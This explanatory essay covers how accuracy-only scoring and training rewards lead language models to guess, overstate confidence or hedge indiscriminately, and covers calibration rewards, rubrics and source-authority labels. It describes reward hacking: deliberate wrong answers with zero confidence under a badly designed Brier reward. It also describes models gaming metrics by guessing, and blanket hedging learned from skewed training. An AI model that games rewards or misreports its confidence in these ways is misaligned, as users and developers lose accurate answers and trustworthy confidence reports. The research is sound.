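Most training and testing rewards a model for being right and ignores whether it had grounds to be sure. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of naming the correct year of a court ruling. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess scores 0.1 points on average and admitting ignorance scores none. Under this rule, guessing has the higher average score whenever the model has any chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this helps explain why hallucinations persist, since developers use such scores to choose their data, methods and models.

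On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer and made far fewer errors. The preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Search tools don't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still improves a model's expected score whenever the search finds nothing useful.

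The usual remedy is to subtract points for errors. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, a model with probability $p$ of being right can expect

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is positive only when $p > t$. With $t$ at 0.75, an error costs 3 points (the preprint misprints this as 2), so a model that is 60 percent sure should decline. Kalai and colleagues also want the question itself to state the scoring rule, so that a model can guess when errors are harmless and hold back when they aren't.

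Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with stated penalties for wrong answers. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, the researchers report negative scores for all four, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher.

The researchers also tested a safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. It reduced errors in every model but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt included the scoring rule, the models did better with the safeguard than without it. This held even when errors carried no penalty, but in that case the researchers had changed the safeguard to pick the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

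Penalties of this kind only teach a model when to answer. A proper scoring rule can also reward degrees of confidence, because a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually hold. The best known is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated confidence $q$ and the outcome, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. If a claim is true with probability $p$, the expected penalty is

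$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

When $p$ is 0.6, the average penalty is 0.40 for reporting full confidence and 0.24 for reporting 0.6. Grading by accuracy gives both reports the same average score, 0.6 points.

### How much current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, asks them factual questions on a wide range of topics. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of questions a model answered wrongly divided by the number it did not answer correctly. The figures below come from the company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

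| Model | Hallucination rate, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

How often a model's answers are wrong also depends on how much it knows. The overall score on this test is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Carbon got 58 percent of the questions right, so it must have got about 5 percent wrong and declined the other 37 percent. Opus scored 48 overall, which implies it got about 65 percent right and 17 percent wrong. Opus knew more, but about one in five of its answers was wrong, compared with one in fourteen of Carbon's.

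Argon declined about half the questions. Out of every 100 questions asked, Carbon got 10 more right than Argon and about 2.5 more wrong, so Argon is the better choice only if a wrong answer does more than about four times as much harm as a right answer does good.

The company's main index partly addresses Kalai and colleagues' complaint. Accuracy on this test makes up 10 percent of the index and avoiding hallucination makes up 5 percent (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If both enter as plain percentages, guessing helps a model like Carbon only when the guess is more than about 58 percent likely to be right. The effect on the index is small, however. GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate was 9 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, which would lower its index score by less than half a point, and its score still rose five points overall. Larger changes can matter, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon*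 (2026) attributes part of that model's high ranking to fewer hallucinations.

Models also do little to mark their guesses. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3 percent of wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64 percent versus 40 percent), but hedges distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with a discrimination score of 0.56 against the 0.5 expected by chance.

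### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built the Brier score into reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards some of a model's answers more than others and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. It has four steps:

1. The model reasons about a question, answers it, analyses how uncertain the answer is and states a confidence between 0 and 1.
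2. A program compares the answer with an answer key.
3. The answer earns 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the Brier penalty for the stated confidence.
4. Training shifts the model towards those of its answers to the question that earned the most.

A right answer given with 0.9 confidence earns 0.99 points, and a wrong one loses 0.81. The point for correctness is essential because, under the Brier penalty alone, a model could deliberately answer wrongly with zero confidence and lose nothing, while a calibrated answer at 0.6 confidence would lose 0.24 on average. With the extra point, the wrong answer still earns nothing, but the calibrated one earns 0.36 on average.

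The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model had to recognise when its documents did not contain the answer. The table compares RLCR with ordinary training that rewards only correctness. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1.

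| Training | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on the trained task and lowered accuracy by about one point. Prompting the model trained only on correctness to analyse its uncertainty reduced that error much less, from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR's calibration error on other tests was still large, at 0.21, and Damani and colleagues report that the RLCR model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

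Such a reward can easily go wrong. If a developer triples the Brier penalty, an answer honestly given 0.6 confidence scores −0.12 on average ($0.6 - 3 \times 0.24$), while a deliberate error with zero confidence scores 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that badly designed rewards can produce this behaviour on real datasets. They also built sound rewards that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and the trained models tended to shift in the expected direction. A legal developer who punishes overconfidence more, to make a model cautious about non-binding rulings, could also make it less sure of binding precedents.

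*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model trained this way also learns only from the confidence values it already produces. If it always states 95 percent, it gets no training signal for 60 percent, even when 60 would have earned a higher reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence that a model expresses while reasoning.

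Calibration rewards suit the parts of a legal or medical answer that can be checked against an answer key, such as whether a case exists, which court decided it and whether a passage supports a claim. Using them to improve a whole paragraph requires a further step.

### Rewarding what the reader takes away

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) score a paragraph by what a reader can predict after reading it. They had Llama 2 7B write many answers to the same request. A stronger model then merged these into one paragraph, adding confidence statements that reflected how often each claim appeared. If 90 percent of the answers named one band and 5 percent another, the paragraph would report roughly those odds. They then trained Llama to write such paragraphs itself.

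The next stage was reinforcement learning. A second model, acting as the reader, received Llama's paragraph and a related question and assigned probabilities to the possible answers. Llama's reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave the correct answer, so 80 percent produced a reward of −0.22 and 20 percent produced −1.61. Llama therefore did best when its wording led the reader to assign high probabilities to true claims and lower ones to uncertain claims.

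The trained model was much better calibrated than versions trained for factual accuracy, and at least as accurate. The improvement held with human readers, and with simulated readers on biomedical questions unlike those in training. Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they already knew, so the experiment shows the effect on people who depend entirely on the model.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful content. In a sample biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, the trained model gave his birthplace as either Ireland or Scotland, but he was born in South Africa. The biography also gave percentages for several of its claims, which would quickly tire a reader.

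Even so, this method comes closest to rewarding proportion, because it scores what an answer leads the reader to believe. In the New York pension manager's case, developers could ask the reader model whether the judge must follow the Ninth Circuit's ruling. An answer that made the ruling sound binding would lose points even if every sentence in it was accurate.

### Rewards from expert rubrics

When good answers vary too much for an answer key, experts can write a rubric, which lists points that an answer should include or avoid. A model then grades the answer on each point, and the weighted total becomes the reward. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) has rubrics from 262 doctors for 5,000 health conversations, some of which involve responding under uncertainty.

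*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) trained a small model on rubrics for medical and science questions. At best, it scored about 30 percent higher in relative terms on HealthBench than a model trained on a judge's single overall rating. A language model wrote the rubrics from reference answers, so the result is better evidence for splitting a judgement into parts than for having experts write the rubrics.

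No published experiment appears to have trained a model on rubrics for the weight of sources. For the novelist in New York who asks whether AI companies may train on her books, a rubric might look like this, with invented points:

| Points | The answer |
|---|---|
| +3 | Says that no court above New York's federal trial judges is known to have decided the question |
| +2 | Identifies Bartz and Kadrey as trial rulings from California |
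| +2 | Reports the Third Circuit's decision in Ross and how its facts differ |
| −4 | Presents any of these rulings as the law in New York |
| −4 | Suggests that a New York judge may simply reject Authors Guild v. Google |

The last row penalises understatement. Without it, a model could earn full marks by calling every source in the answer non-binding.

### Whether preference training favours confident prose

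Developers also train models on people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the main model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) asserts that this training "rewards confident responses regardless of correctness".

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models favoured answers with high stated confidence, whatever their quality. The five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested also gave hedged answers lower scores. These results are about reward models, and the final model's behaviour also depends on the rest of its training.

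Evidence on how training on human feedback affects calibration is mixed. Band and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions became less calibrated after this training, but add that a simple adjustment fixes the problem. Damani and colleagues cite a study in which such models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their underlying probabilities. Annotators in the *MetaFaith* study usually preferred hedges that matched the model's confidence. A developer could therefore keep preference training but check whether the reward model scores a specific, justified qualification below a flat overstatement.

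### When there is no outcome to score against

RLCR needs questions with known correct answers, and Band and colleagues' method has a reader forecast answers that the researchers already know. Tan and colleagues explicitly assume that every question has a well-defined set of correct answers, which isn't true of much of the law. For example, whether attorney-client privilege protects AI chats in Texas has no settled answer until a court with authority over the judge hearing the case decides it.

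A program can reward a model for correctly answering questions with definite, rule-based answers, such as whether Heppner binds a Texas judge, whether a higher court has vacated a ruling, or whether a journal has retracted a paper. There is no comparable outcome to check against when a model judges how much persuasive force a non-binding ruling has or how far to trust a single study, so a developer needs a substitute.

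Expert judgement is the obvious substitute, but experts have their own views of the merits. Curl and Kshirsagar, who call Heppner flawed, would probably give it less weight than Langan and colleagues, who mostly defend it. A panel with opposing views helps balance these differences, but it doesn't correct a bias that all its members share, such as respect for famous judges or universities. Reputation can legitimately make a judge's ruling more persuasive to other judges, but it doesn't compensate for a trial's small sample.

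Later appellate decisions cover a skewed sample of rulings, although they look more objective. Most losing parties never appeal, and some cases settle first, as Bartz did. The U.S. Supreme Court chooses its cases and reverses roughly two-thirds of the decisions it reviews, so a model trained on those results would learn to treat lower-court rulings as usually wrong.

An appeal also decides whether a ruling was right, not how much it settled at the time. Suppose a model wrote in 2026 that "the law" gives AI chats no protection, and the Supreme Court agreed in 2029. Training on that outcome would reward the model for overstating what the ruling had settled in 2026. Over many cases, a proper scoring rule would teach the model to give realistic odds that a ruling will survive appeal, but even a ruling with a 90 percent chance of surviving doesn't bind a judge in another circuit.

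How later judges treated a ruling may be a better measure of its persuasive force. A developer could have a model estimate how likely another judge was to follow each of a set of older trial rulings, then compare the estimates with later decisions. This sample is also biased, because judges mostly discuss rulings that a party has cited to them, and the model may have seen the later decisions in training. But this test measures whether judges were persuaded, and it would supply far more cases than Supreme Court reversals do.

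Science has a milder version of the same problem. Replications provide outcomes, but researchers choose which studies to repeat. A small trial is also weak evidence when it stands alone, even if a large trial later confirms it, so a model's earlier description of it as weak was accurate.

### Changing what the model sees

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change the documents it receives. Retrieval systems usually cut long documents into passages. The name of the court is on the first page of an opinion, so a passage from page nine may reach the model without the court's name. A system can fix this by attaching a short record to every passage. For Heppner, the record might read: "Federal trial court, Southern District of New York, February 2026. Binds no other court. Later treatment last checked 5 December 2026."

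Much of the information about a source's status already exists. CourtListener records which court issued an opinion, PubMed labels medical papers by publication type, and Crossref's database lists retractions. Information on how later courts have treated a case is harder to get, because the most complete records belong to commercial services called citators. Even owning a citator doesn't guarantee correct answers. LexisNexis owns Shepard's, one of the two leading American citators, but Magesh and colleagues found that its AI tool answered a question about abortion law with a standard that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

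The system also needs the location of the dispute, but models seldom point out when it is missing. In *Wrong with Confidence*, only 27 of 471 answers to questions with missing context stated an assumption or noted the gap. A legal product can ask for the user's state before it searches.

Labels help only if the model uses them. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained models on documents labelled for credibility. These models outperformed ordinary retrieval systems, even when many of the documents were unreliable. The result is encouraging for court labels, but authority is more complicated than credibility because it changes with the user's location. The experiment also doesn't show that labels would work without training.

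Search rankings can also account for authority. Suppose a trial ruling matches the query with a similarity of 0.80 and an appeals decision with 0.62, and the system rates their authority at 0.2 and 1.0. If the system multiplies authority by 0.1 and adds it to similarity, the trial ruling stays ahead, 0.82 to 0.72. If it multiplies authority by 0.3 instead, the appeals decision leads, 0.92 to 0.86. The higher weight helps if the appeals decision answers the question, but on a new issue such as AI chats, it could push the only rulings on point far down the list. A safer design first removes irrelevant passages and then lists binding sources ahead of persuasive ones.

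A model can't tell from the order of the results why a source comes first. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) found that models relied heavily on how relevant a web page was to the question and largely ignored features such as scientific references. Systems therefore need to label each source's authority as well as rank sources by it.

A separate checking model can compare the draft answer with the labels and flag sentences such as "the law is" when the only source is a trial ruling. This is a narrower task than judging the whole answer, and a program can do part of it by looking up the court. The table gives the closest test of each change:

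| Change | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction status | The search tool Consensus, before and after it added better retraction data | Cited far fewer retracted papers |
| Credibility labels | Pan and colleagues | Helped models trained to use them |
| Court level, binding status and later treatment | No direct test of the labels | Unknown |
| Ranking by authority | No direct test for legal or medical weight | Unknown |
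| A second model that must agree | Demir | About half as many wrong holdings, but more unnecessary reviews |
| A prompt against inaccuracies | Peters and Chin-Yee | More overgeneralisation in most models |
| A prompt to grade the evidence | Polzak and colleagues | Lower accuracy for the model reported |
| A prompt stating the cost of errors | Kalai and colleagues | More abstention, but still too little |

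Instructions are the easiest change to make but have the weakest record. Those in the table either requested accuracy in general or required an estimate that the model may not have had the information to make. An instruction such as "For each ruling, name the court and say whether it binds the user's court" is more likely to work because a label can supply those facts. A developer can test it in an afternoon by changing only the court in a set of prompts.

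### Blanket hedging and excessive deference

A model learns to hedge on everything when its training mostly rewards hedging. If 80 percent of the training questions involve weak sources, a model can get 80 percent right by calling everything unsettled. To prevent this, a developer can train on pairs of questions that differ only in the court, so that the ruling is binding in one and not in the other, and reward the model only when it gets both right. A model that always hedges then gets no reward. The developer has to test the model on other pairs, because good scores on the training pairs may only mean that it has learned those pairs.

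Labels can be outdated or false. A ruling recorded as "not overruled" last month may have been overruled since, and a model trained to trust labels will confidently repeat the error. Each record therefore needs a date. Records should also come from the system and never from the document, because otherwise the text of a web page could label the page binding authority and the model would treat it as such.

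The most serious risk of training a model to respect authority is that it will defer too much. Models already give up correct answers when an official-looking text contradicts them, as the test with altered EU regulations showed. Rewarding them whenever they side with the higher-ranking source could make this worse.

Deference is right when a source's rank settles the question, as a Second Circuit holding does for a federal court in Manhattan. The World Health Organization's statement that COVID-19 was not airborne did not warrant deference, because that question depended on evidence. Agency guidance can raise both kinds of question. An IRS publication may be right about how the agency will treat a deduction but wrong about the statute.

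The training examples need to include official sources that were wrong, together with the evidence against them. They also need to include cases where the official body was right and a popular preprint was wrong, or the model may learn to side with critics. In both cases, training should reward the model for stating the official body's position, whether the user has to comply with it, and how good the evidence for it is.
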